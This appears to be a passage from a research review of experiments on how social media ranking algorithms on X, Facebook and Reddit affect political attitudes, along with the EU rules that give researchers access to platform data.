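The estimates for switching on are less certain because only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants had started on the chronological feed. In a group of that size, the combined index had to move by about 0.085 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.06, the experiment would fail to detect it about seven times in ten, and any significant estimate in the right direction would be too large. The true effect could therefore be well below 0.12. The budget determined the sample size, and the researchers did not formally calculate beforehand how many people they needed.

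Testing many outcomes also increases the risk of false positives. The researchers' main results cover seven outcomes (the six above, plus wellbeing) for each of the two switches, which gives 14 estimates. Five are significant, all for switching on. A very strict correction for 14 tests would require a p-value below 0.0036. The combined index, at 0.004, is almost at that limit, but the separate results for policy priorities and the Trump investigations would not remain significant. This correction is probably too severe, since the outcomes overlap and four of the five significant estimates are effects on attitudes in the same direction.

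Participants knew which feed they had because they had to select it themselves. They also knew that the study was about X's feed, but not what its hypotheses were. A demand effect could have changed their answers, but to explain the results it would have had to make people more conservative when they switched to the algorithm without making them more liberal when they switched away from it. Dropout was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7% against 20.9%), but the results held under pessimistic assumptions about who had dropped out.

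#### Observed and reported compliance

Compliance was 89.15% among people whose browser extension recorded their setting, and 85.38% by self-report in the full sample. If people had exaggerated their compliance, we would expect the self-reported rate to be higher than the recorded one.

This does not establish that the self-reports were accurate, because the two rates come from different samples. Only 599 people ran the extension during the second survey, for extra pay and on a desktop computer, and they may have been more cooperative than the rest. The extension also recorded the setting only at the moment it ran, while the survey question covered seven weeks, so someone could have forgotten the instructions for a month and still been on the assigned feed that day. To validate the answers, the researchers would need to compare both measures for the same people over the same period.

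### What the algorithm showed people

The extension saved posts from both feeds for each person who used it, about 268,000 per feed in total. A language model labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account that posted it, and the researchers checked samples of the labels against human judgments.

Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists' posts were 27.4% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58.1% less common. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common and liberal posts 3.1% more common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in the algorithmic feed (33.0% against 17.1% of all posts), probably in part because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

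The attitude effects came mostly from Republicans and independents, although the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats. That share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one for Democrats, compared with 52.4% and 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This does not fit well with a simple account in which people move towards whatever their feed adds. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more open to conservative messages. However, extremely few Democrats considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, so that measure had little room to show an effect on them if the algorithmic feed worked mainly by reinforcing existing views. The sample was also too small for reliable comparisons between parties.

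In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the effects seem to work through engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. On X in 2023, many of the posts that got reactions happened to be conservative, which plausibly explains why the feed leaned that way. This is a weaker explanation of how opinions changed, since a highly engaging post can also be persuasive. The effects remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people used X afterwards, so extra time on the platform is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That adjustment is imperfect, because the assigned feed itself affected use.

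### Following accounts and keeping them

The accounts that participants followed provide a behavioural measure that may help explain the asymmetry. After the second survey, Gauthier and colleagues collected these lists for the 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their usernames, just under half of the sample. Only 556 of them had started on the chronological feed.

In that smaller group, assignment to the algorithmic feed increased follows of conservative accounts by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31) and of conservative activists by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on follows of liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. These comparisons are valid only if the assigned feed did not affect who agreed to share a username.

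The extension also saved the chronological feed for people who were using the algorithmic one, so the researchers could compare posts from the accounts each group followed under the same chronological ordering. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in this ordering was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not. The groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

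Gauthier and colleagues use these findings to explain why switching the algorithm on changed opinions while switching it off did not. Someone who starts using the algorithm sees posts from a conservative activist and follows the activist. If the person later returns to the chronological feed, they still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows every followed account, and the posts can continue to influence them.

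#### The parts of this explanation that nobody randomised

Random assignment supports the claims that switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions and whom they followed, and that switching it off for seven weeks had no detectable effect on either. It doesn't show that the followed accounts caused the change in opinions. The MovieLens experiment had the same mediation problem, because researchers randomised recommendations but not beliefs. The algorithm might have changed opinions through the posts it displayed, and people might then have followed activists they had come to agree with.

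The researchers also inferred, rather than observed, how long-term users had found the accounts they followed. These users kept following much the same kinds of accounts after they stopped using the algorithm. Some of the accounts probably came from recommendations, and others from friends, news stories or searches.

No group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless reports that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", and Costa's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* makes a similar claim. The evidence combines people who started using the algorithm and changed with people who stopped using it and did not change back. Combining them is reasonable only if the two groups would respond similarly.

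The two sets of users may differ because people chose their original feed. The researchers reweighted each set to match the other's recorded characteristics, such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't balance unrecorded traits. For example, people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm might be unusually sensitive to it.

Several other explanations also fit. Opinions may persist without further exposure. People may be able to acquire a view in seven weeks but need longer to lose one. Novelty might also explain part of the effect of switching the ranking on. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist whose reaction Science Media Centre Spain also published, notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or weakens over the long term.

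### Why "switching it off changed nothing" does not mean "it has no effect"

To conclude from the Facebook result that feed algorithms do not affect political attitudes, one must assume that any effect disappears soon after people stop using the algorithm.

Suppose a user's support for stricter immigration policy would be 50 out of 100 if they had never used the algorithm, and is 56 after several years with it. Researchers then switch the algorithm off for three months. If support stays at 56, the effects are

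effect of switching off = 56 − 56 = 0,

effect of having used the algorithm = 56 − 50 = 6.

Both figures are correct, but the experiment measures only the first. To estimate the second, researchers need people whose attitudes the algorithm has not already changed.

X's chronological users are the closest available group, and the table of four groups fits this account quite well. The people who stayed on the chronological feed gave the least conservative answers. The other three groups, which had all used the algorithm before or during the experiment, gave similar answers. Differences in who chose each feed could explain part of this pattern, because random assignment makes the first two rows comparable with each other and the last two comparable with each other, but doesn't make the two pairs comparable.

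Many of the chronological users had probably used the algorithm at some point, though, because it was X's default and they had actively chosen to leave it. If exposure has a lasting effect, it should already have affected them before the experiment began. Persistence could still explain the result if they had left the algorithm early, or if its selections had changed since then. Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues stress that the effects may depend on the platform's owner and the period. They also accept that X could have altered its algorithm during the study without their knowledge, which is the problem that affected the Facebook experiment.

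The X results therefore weaken the inference from Facebook's null result, but they don't show that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone. The algorithm may have already influenced users before the experiment, or it may have had little influence on them at all. The platforms' content also differs, with political posts making up about half of the posts that the extension saved on X but only 13.5% of feeds in the Facebook experiment. An experiment that introduced Facebook's algorithm to people who had been without it would be more informative than another one that removed it.

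Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left a platform. Deactivating Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced a measure of political polarization. Deactivation before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm, so its effects are compatible with followed accounts sustaining people's opinions. But it also cuts them off from friends, adverts and everything else on the service, so these experiments can't isolate the role of followed accounts.

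A change to the ranking can also affect the network without significantly affecting individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* contrasts its model, in which a chronological feed lowers segregation, with the lack of a significant effect on individual polarization on X.

A longer experiment on X could test the persistence explanation directly. Researchers would recruit people who use the chronological feed, assign a random half to the algorithm for seven weeks, and then return everyone to the chronological feed for another seven. At the switch back, they would ask a random half of those who had used the algorithm to unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions moved back only among people asked to unfollow, the followed accounts would be sustaining the change. If opinions did not move back in either half, the new views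 would be persisting without support from the feed.

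## Experiments that change feeds from outside the platform

Switching off a ranking algorithm changes many things in a feed at once, and the effects of these changes on attitudes may cancel out. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the platform's algorithm running and changing only one kind of content. They don't need the platform's help if volunteers install a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages before the user sees them.

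### How an extension changes a feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension to reorder X's algorithmic feed during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how the extension worked.

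1. When someone opens the feed, X sends the browser a batch of about 35 posts, including adverts. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards it to the researchers' server, while X's loading symbol keeps turning.
2. A small language model picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, checks each political post for eight attitudes that may harm democracy, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expresses at least four of them counts as hostile.
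4. The server moves hostile posts down the list or inserts extra ones, depending on the person's group, and returns the list to the browser.
5. The browser displays the new list as if X had sent it. The extension records which posts stay on screen for at least a second and what the user does with them.

This process added a delay of about three seconds when people first opened the feed. The control group's posts went through the same process but came back in their original order, so the delay was the same for everyone. Otherwise, a slower feed might have caused some of the differences between the groups.

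A browser extension can easily move or hide posts that the platform has sent. To add posts, researchers need their own collection of posts, because they can't search everything on the platform. Piccardi and colleagues used posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning in the previous 24 hours.

### Ten days on X

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans from two online survey panels. Participants had to use X on a computer and have feeds with at least 5% political posts. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 completed the study. About two thirds were Democrats.

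The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days, and then the treatment groups saw altered feeds for seven. In the first experiment (727 people), the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second (529 people), it inserted extra hostile posts at random positions, and the treatment group saw 23% more than the control group.

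Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), in surveys before and after the experiment and in short questions in the feed. Some of the in-feed questions were about emotions instead. The table shows the difference between treatment and control groups in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
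|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference in the effects between Democrats and Republicans. They compare the size of the effects on warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The comparison applies only to size, because a shift measured after one week may not last as the long-term rise has.

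#### In the feed and the day after

The in-feed questions appeared where a hostile post had been or would have been. In the first experiment, people in the control group might therefore have answered just after reading a hostile post, while people in the treatment group answered at the same point in the feed without the post there. Some of the difference between the groups' answers is probably a momentary reaction to the post.

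The later survey is better evidence of a changed attitude because people answered it away from X, a day after the experiment ended. The effects on warmth were about as large as those measured in the feed, although their confidence intervals almost reach zero and there was no follow-up survey a month later.

The later survey did not detect the effects on anger and sadness. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects were short-lived. But the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, and people may not remember that accurately enough for the survey to detect a difference of a few points.

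Demand effects seem unlikely to explain the results. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed changes that the researchers had not made.

#### Unequal doses

The two treatments had effects of similar size even though one removed 91% of hostile posts and the other added only 23%. If warmth changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, we would expect removing them to have about four times the effect of adding them.

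The added posts may have been more potent than the removed ones, because the extension chose them at random from the 100 most hostile available and put them where people would see them. Each additional hostile post may also have less effect than the one before, but then removing nearly all of them should have had a large effect. The simplest explanation is chance, since the intervals are wide enough for one true effect to be several times the other.

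#### Likes and time spent

The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on engagement. With fewer hostile posts, people reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15% compared with 4.96%. With more hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group. Engagement rose with the number of hostile posts in every comparison, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect.

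The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the published version, reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Removing hostile posts probably reduces engagement on X a little. A company that measured only engagement would have seen a small drop and missed the change in attitudes.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

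In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit society, chose three entries, and added two algorithms of their own. They then randomly assigned people to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' normal rankings.

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning, according to software from Google's Jigsaw unit.
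- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down content such as insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
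- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The experiment ran for six months from September 2024 and included 9,386 people. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election, and in January before the presidential inauguration.

#### Effects on attitudes

The table shows effects relative to the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. "Experience" combines questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Bold figures are significant at the 5% level.

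| Algorithm | Affective polarization | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
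| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The main result is a fall of 0.027 standard deviations in affective polarization across all five algorithms, enough to move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 49th percentile. The standard error is 0.012, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to just below zero. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the researchers' summary of the results, describes the change as small but important, partly because it compares well with similar experiments.

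The polarization index combines thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This change is not significant at the 5% level, since its interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.1.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, the gap narrowed because people felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

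Two of the algorithms had statistically significant effects on polarization individually, but this is weak evidence that they work better than the other three. All five estimates have the same sign, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish Uprank Bridging from the version that also moved toxic posts down. With samples of this size, an estimate for one algorithm had to reach about 0.035 to be significant, so the two significant estimates are probably too large.

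The experiment had no significant overall effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Even Add News did not improve scores on a quiz about recent headlines, so it is unclear how it reduced polarization. The quiz was a noisy measure, though, because it had only five headlines each time.

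The researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance. Under a very strict correction for ten tests, the decline in people's experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization would not. This correction is arguably too harsh on polarization, because four of the five algorithms were specifically designed to reduce it.

The questions placed in the feed also showed no significant effects, unlike those in the ten-day experiment. This is mostly because the estimates were imprecise. Participants gave only 2,721 answers about their feelings towards the other party over the whole study. The standard error was almost half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, equivalent to nearly 5 degrees on the thermometer, so the study could not have detected a shift of 2 or 3 degrees.

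#### Effects on time spent

With most of the new algorithms, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform already faces a trade-off between engagement and benefits to society.

The figures for all five algorithms together need careful reading because they are almost identical to those for the two bridging algorithms combined, although Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. This may be due to the statistical model, which compares people who are equally far into the treatment on the same date. The researchers counted the control group's time in treatment from the start of the two bridging algorithms, a month before the other three, so the model would have no control group for most people on the later algorithms. A simple average of the five estimates gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes a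 day on X, instead of 0.32.

Chance differences at the start could also have contributed. Before the feeds changed, the treatment groups averaged 1.1 more minutes a day on Facebook than the control group and 0.9 fewer on X, though neither gap was significant. The analysis uses difference-in-differences, so if part of each gap was temporary, its disappearance would look as if the changed feeds had reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X.

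The results still show that researchers can't infer a feed's effect on polarization from its effect on time spent, or the reverse. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization while people spent more time on X and less on Facebook. Diverse Approval reduced time on X with no detectable effect on polarization. Add News reduced polarization but made people's reported experiences worse, so a feed can improve on one self-report measure and get worse on another. Stray and colleagues suggest that reading more bad news, or losing posts they valued, may have made the experience less pleasant for some users.

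### Who stayed in the experiment

A total of 16,823 people completed the Challenge's first survey, but only 5,700 (34%) answered again before the election and 3,739 (22%) in January. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000 responses to the last survey.

The sample is the 9,386 people who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The published group sizes add up to 9,709, apparently because they include some people who kept the extension but did not finish the first survey. The 5,700 answers before the election must also include people outside the sample, since only 53% of the sample, or about 5,000 people, answered at least one of the later surveys.

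Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the one-week rule is fairly safe because everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first two weeks. The assigned algorithm therefore could not have caused anyone to remove the extension in the first week. The rule makes the sample less typical of social media users, because it favours people who tolerate research software. Using a cutoff of two days or two weeks instead gave nearly the same effect on polarization.

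Losing people from the later surveys is more worrying because it happened after the feeds had changed. The researchers checked whether the treatment affected who answered:

- The response rate was 0.3 percentage points higher with the new algorithms than in the control group, with a standard error of 1.2 points.
- No single algorithm had a response rate significantly different from the control group's.
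- People's initial characteristics, including their polarization, predicted whether they would answer about equally well in both groups.

These checks make a large bias unlikely, but the effect on polarization is small enough for a small bias to matter. Suppose 3% of the people who would have answered in the treatment groups became more polarized by one standard deviation and stopped answering for that reason. Without their answers, the average change would be about 0.03 standard deviations lower, a difference as large as the reported effect. The response rate would fall by less than 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of the first check. The third check wouldn't detect the problem either, because it uses characteristics recorded before the feeds changed.

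#### Desktop use

The extension changed feeds only in a desktop browser. To join the Challenge, people had to say that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer, so many of them still saw unaltered feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much larger the effect would have been if the phone feeds had changed too.

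Most participants spent little time on the feeds that were altered. In the weeks before the change, they spent a median of about 2.6 minutes a day on the desktop version of Facebook and well under a minute on X. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed to use X only in the browser and spent a median of 19 minutes a day on it.

### Short and long exposure

The six-month experiment had a smaller effect than the ten-day one, but its participants also spent much less time each day on the altered feeds, so comparing the two gives little evidence about how effects develop over time. The effect on attitudes might grow with continued exposure, or people might react at first and then get used to the new feed.

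"Six months" also overstates how long people had used the new algorithms before they reported their attitudes. By the January survey, they had used them for three to four months. Three of the algorithms began on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October, and the pre-election survey opened on 29 October, so some people had used an altered Facebook feed for only about a week when they answered. The main estimate combines both surveys, so it can't show whether the effect grew between them.

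Stray and colleagues think they measured close to the full effect because users generally adjust to a new algorithm over about three months, but this remains a guess for attitudes. Neither experiment tested whether a change lasts after the feed returns to normal.

#### A purpose-built video platform

Researchers can control exposure more tightly by building their own platform. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments on a video site made for the research. Liu and colleagues varied the recommendations and measured both what people watched and their attitudes. Short exposure to recommendations like those in a filter bubble had limited effects on polarization.

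Measuring both outcomes helps distinguish a change in what people watch from a change in what they think. Researchers who control the site know every option each person had, so they can check whether people chose, for example, more conservative videos than those options alone would predict. The attitude survey then shows whether watching different videos changed people's opinions.

A constructed site also avoids the problem of personalised histories, because researchers can give everyone the same starting point. However, it lacks much of what might make a real feed persuasive, such as posts from friends and from accounts people have followed for years. People may also pay more attention than usual because they know they are in a study. Stray and colleagues call the effects found on simulated platforms inconclusive and warn that they may not generalise to ordinary use.

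Short experiments, whether on a real platform or a constructed one, also can't show whether small effects add up. A feed that barely changes anyone in one sitting might have a noticeable effect over hundreds of sittings if the changes accumulate, or none if people forget each session by the next.

The limited effects on the video site are compatible with those on X, because the treatments differed in content as well as in setting. Filter-bubble recommendations change which political side people hear from, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed how hostile the posts were. The Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on attitudes. Hostility may affect feelings about the other party more than political slant does, but nobody has compared the two in a single experiment.

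### Altered content and the algorithm already in use

The experiment on X provides good evidence that exposure to hostile posts can change how people feel about the other party. Whether X's own algorithm had made its users more hostile depends on what they would have seen without it. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an expert who similarly says that the evidence is about amplifying one specific kind of content, rather than the general idea that algorithms polarize people.

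Suppose that, for an average user, warmth towards the other party depends only on the number of hostile posts:

| Feed | Hostile posts per 100 | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm with hostile posts moved down | 1 | 32 |
| X's algorithm | 10 | 30 |
| Chronological feed | 15 | 29 |

X's algorithm makes this user 2 degrees colder than the altered feed would, but 1 degree warmer than the chronological feed would. An extension experiment measures only the first difference, so it cannot show whether the hostile posts are there because the algorithm favours them or because the people this user follows write a lot of them.

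Other studies suggest that engagement-based ranking favours political hostility and moral outrage. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm in 2023 selected tweets that were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents than those in a chronological feed. Northwestern University reports that an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before an election and nearly 80% after it, relative to a chronological feed. Users of the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

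Together, these findings imply that ranking by engagement makes people colder towards the other party only if the extra hostile posts affect people as much as the ones Piccardi and colleagues inserted, and nothing else about the feed offsets them. Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole algorithm on or off in their experiment on X, and estimated zero effect on partisanship and affective polarization. The algorithm may not have increased hostile posts enough to matter in 2023, or other changes in the feed may have cancelled out their effect.

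Researchers could test this by combining the two designs. They would randomly assign people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and use an extension to move hostile posts down for half of each group. If the algorithm made people colder only when hostile posts stayed in place, those posts would be the likely cause.

An extension also can't show what would happen if a platform adopted a new ranking for everyone. Only the volunteers' feeds change, while their friends and the people who write the posts carry on as before. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more, because less polarized users would share less polarizing content and writers would have a reason to be more constructive. Writers might also learn to write posts that score well with the classifier without being more constructive, but they have no reason to try this when only a few thousand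 volunteers are affected.

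## Who can run these studies

Most outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking algorithm or see its logs, which limits the methods they can use.

| Method | What researchers need | Who can run it | Asks users what they believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long A/B test with a post-period | Control of the ranking algorithm, activity logs | The platform | Rarely |
| Switching ranking on or off | A feed setting that users can change, or the platform's help; a survey panel | Outsiders on X, Meta with academics on Facebook | Yes |
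| Reordering by browser extension | An extension, a server, volunteers who use a computer | Outsiders | Yes |
| Purpose-built site | A recommender, content, participants | Outsiders | Yes |
| Estimating preferences from logs | Records of what users saw and chose | The platform, or outsiders it gives data to | No |
| Audit with automated accounts | Scripts and fake accounts | Outsiders | No |
| Analysis of public ratings or posts | Public data | Outsiders | Only through ratings |

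Even public data have become harder to get. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*).

### Whole populations and survey panels

A platform already has most of what a behavioural experiment needs: the users, the software to assign them to groups, and the logs. Adding another million people costs little, and the main expense may be the revenue lost if one group gets a worse service. These low costs are how Pandora could keep millions of listeners in fixed groups for 21 months.

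Twitter ran an even longer comparison. In 2016, the company introduced a ranking algorithm that learned from users, but it kept over 11 million of them on a chronological feed (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*). Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later compared the tweets this group saw in 2020 with those seen by people who had the algorithm. The algorithm often more than doubled people's chance of seeing political items. In all but one of the countries studied, it amplified right-wing politicians' tweets more than those of left-wing politicians.

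That study measured exposure, but the same two groups would have been well suited to studying attitudes, because one had never been exposed to the algorithm, whereas most participants in the Facebook and X experiments had. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,400 answers per group, or 0.16% of Twitter's chronological group. One feed may have driven more people off Twitter than the other over four years, which would have biased the comparison, but it would still have come much closer to measuring the cumulative effect than a seven-week experiment can.

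Companies sometimes add survey questions to their tests. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief*, cite a Wall Street Journal report of an Instagram test in which hiding like counts on posts reduced users' "negative social comparison" scores by 2%. Political questions are probably more awkward for a company, because users may wonder what it will do with their answers. A university team can promise users that the platform will never see their answers.

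Surveys can also be fairly cheap on a small scale. In the 2023 experiment on X, paying people who completed the second survey cost about $12,400, not counting YouGov's fees or the extra pay for using the extension. But the sample included only a small group of people who had not already been using the algorithmic feed.

Outside researchers can avoid the problem of earlier exposure by recruiting people who are new to a platform. Knott and colleagues' 2022 report describes a study by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, who asked young adults in East Jerusalem to join Twitter for four months. One randomly chosen group identified themselves and their existing social networks when they joined, which gave the recommender information to use, and the other group joined without providing it. At the end, the groups did not differ overall in radicalisation. The researchers found differences that depended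 on the structure of people's social networks, but the sample was small and such a subgroup pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Using companies' tests to answer public questions

Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, proposed that companies' own experiments should also serve the public. They were writing for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and AI experts. They argued that outside studies get conflicting results on whether recommenders lead people to harmful content partly because the methods are weak and, in particular, because outside researchers can't properly vary the recommender. Companies vary it constantly, but mainly to find out what keeps users engaged. A government could ask a company to add measures of harmful content to tests it was already running, so the study itself wouldn't change anyone's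 feed. New Zealand's government invited one company to try this.

The proposal concentrates on terrorist and violent extremist content, because companies and governments were already cooperating on it. The 2022 report sets out how a study would work:

1. **Design.** Outside researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and settle the question, the method and the form of the eventual paper with the company's engineers, lawyers and managers.
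2. **Implementation.** The team registers its plan and hypothesis in advance, so that the company can't report only the results it likes. Outside researchers work inside the company to check that the study follows the plan.
3. **Publication.** Both sides write a standard scientific paper.

Registration doesn't stop managers from refusing a study they expect to be embarrassing. Outside researchers also need to know about every other change to the feed during the study, as the dispute over Meta's 2020 emergency measures showed.

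#### What the proposed measures assume

Knott and colleagues suggest two kinds of behavioural measure. Endpoint metrics count engagement with terrorist content or searches for it. Pathway metrics count engagement with related material, such as hate speech or posts that a platform classes as borderline.

Endpoint metrics need very large samples because the behaviour they measure is rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 engages with terrorist content in a month, and a new version of the recommender raises that by a fifth. A test would need about 4.3 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Platforms also remove such content as soon as they identify it. Knott and colleagues therefore suggest using stored data from earlier tests, which may include reactions to videos that the platform only later recognised as terrorist material. Pathway metrics provide more data, but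 using them means assuming that people who engage with hate speech are more likely to move on to something worse.

The reports assume that both kinds of metric reflect users' attitudes. But people may click on more borderline videos only because the new version shows them more of these videos, and some will comment in order to object. Searches are better evidence, though journalists search for extremist material too. A government worried about exposure to terrorist content may need only the raw difference between versions. To show that attitudes had changed, the company would also have to give both groups the same items afterwards, or survey some of the users.

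### From voluntary studies to a legal right

In 2022 the governments of the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft. In 2024, Knott and colleagues called for a firmer arrangement under the Digital Services Act, an EU law. The act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 requires them to give researchers data. The European Commission was still drafting the detailed rules, and Knott and colleagues argued in their brief that these should let approved researchers run their own A/B tests.

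Under that proposal, a researcher would try a change on a simulated platform first, then on the company's internal evaluators, and only then on users who had explicitly consented. Regulators would choose a limited number of studies on scientific and ethical grounds, much as they do with medical trials. According to the brief, the Act's rules for auditors already mention experiments.

The European Commission's final rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), list examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. A platform can object that the requested data don't exist, so researchers can ask for the results of a test that a company has already run but can't require it to run a new one. The examples don't include survey answers, although the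 list is not exhaustive.

Old tests could still be useful. If a platform kept its logs after a long test ended, researchers could look for differences between the former groups and use the exposure records to check whether the groups' feeds had become the same.

#### Who qualifies

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions for each. For data already public on a platform, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what their research needs. Staff of non-profit organisations can qualify. For internal data such as exposure histories, researchers must also belong to a research institution, commit to publishing their results free of charge, and be approved by a national regulator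 as "vetted researchers".

Both routes require the research to concern systemic risks in the EU. These include harm to elections and civic discourse, so a study of whether a feed changes Europeans' political attitudes should qualify. A study of whether Netflix changes people's taste in films probably wouldn't, nor would one concerning only Americans.

The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. This is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time of its *Researcher survey report* (2025). The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request for the data or explain why it won't, though it can extend the deadline. The platform can then ask for changes to the request, but commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal.

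#### What researchers have received

Researchers have been able to apply for access to internal data since the end of October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any applications, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*.

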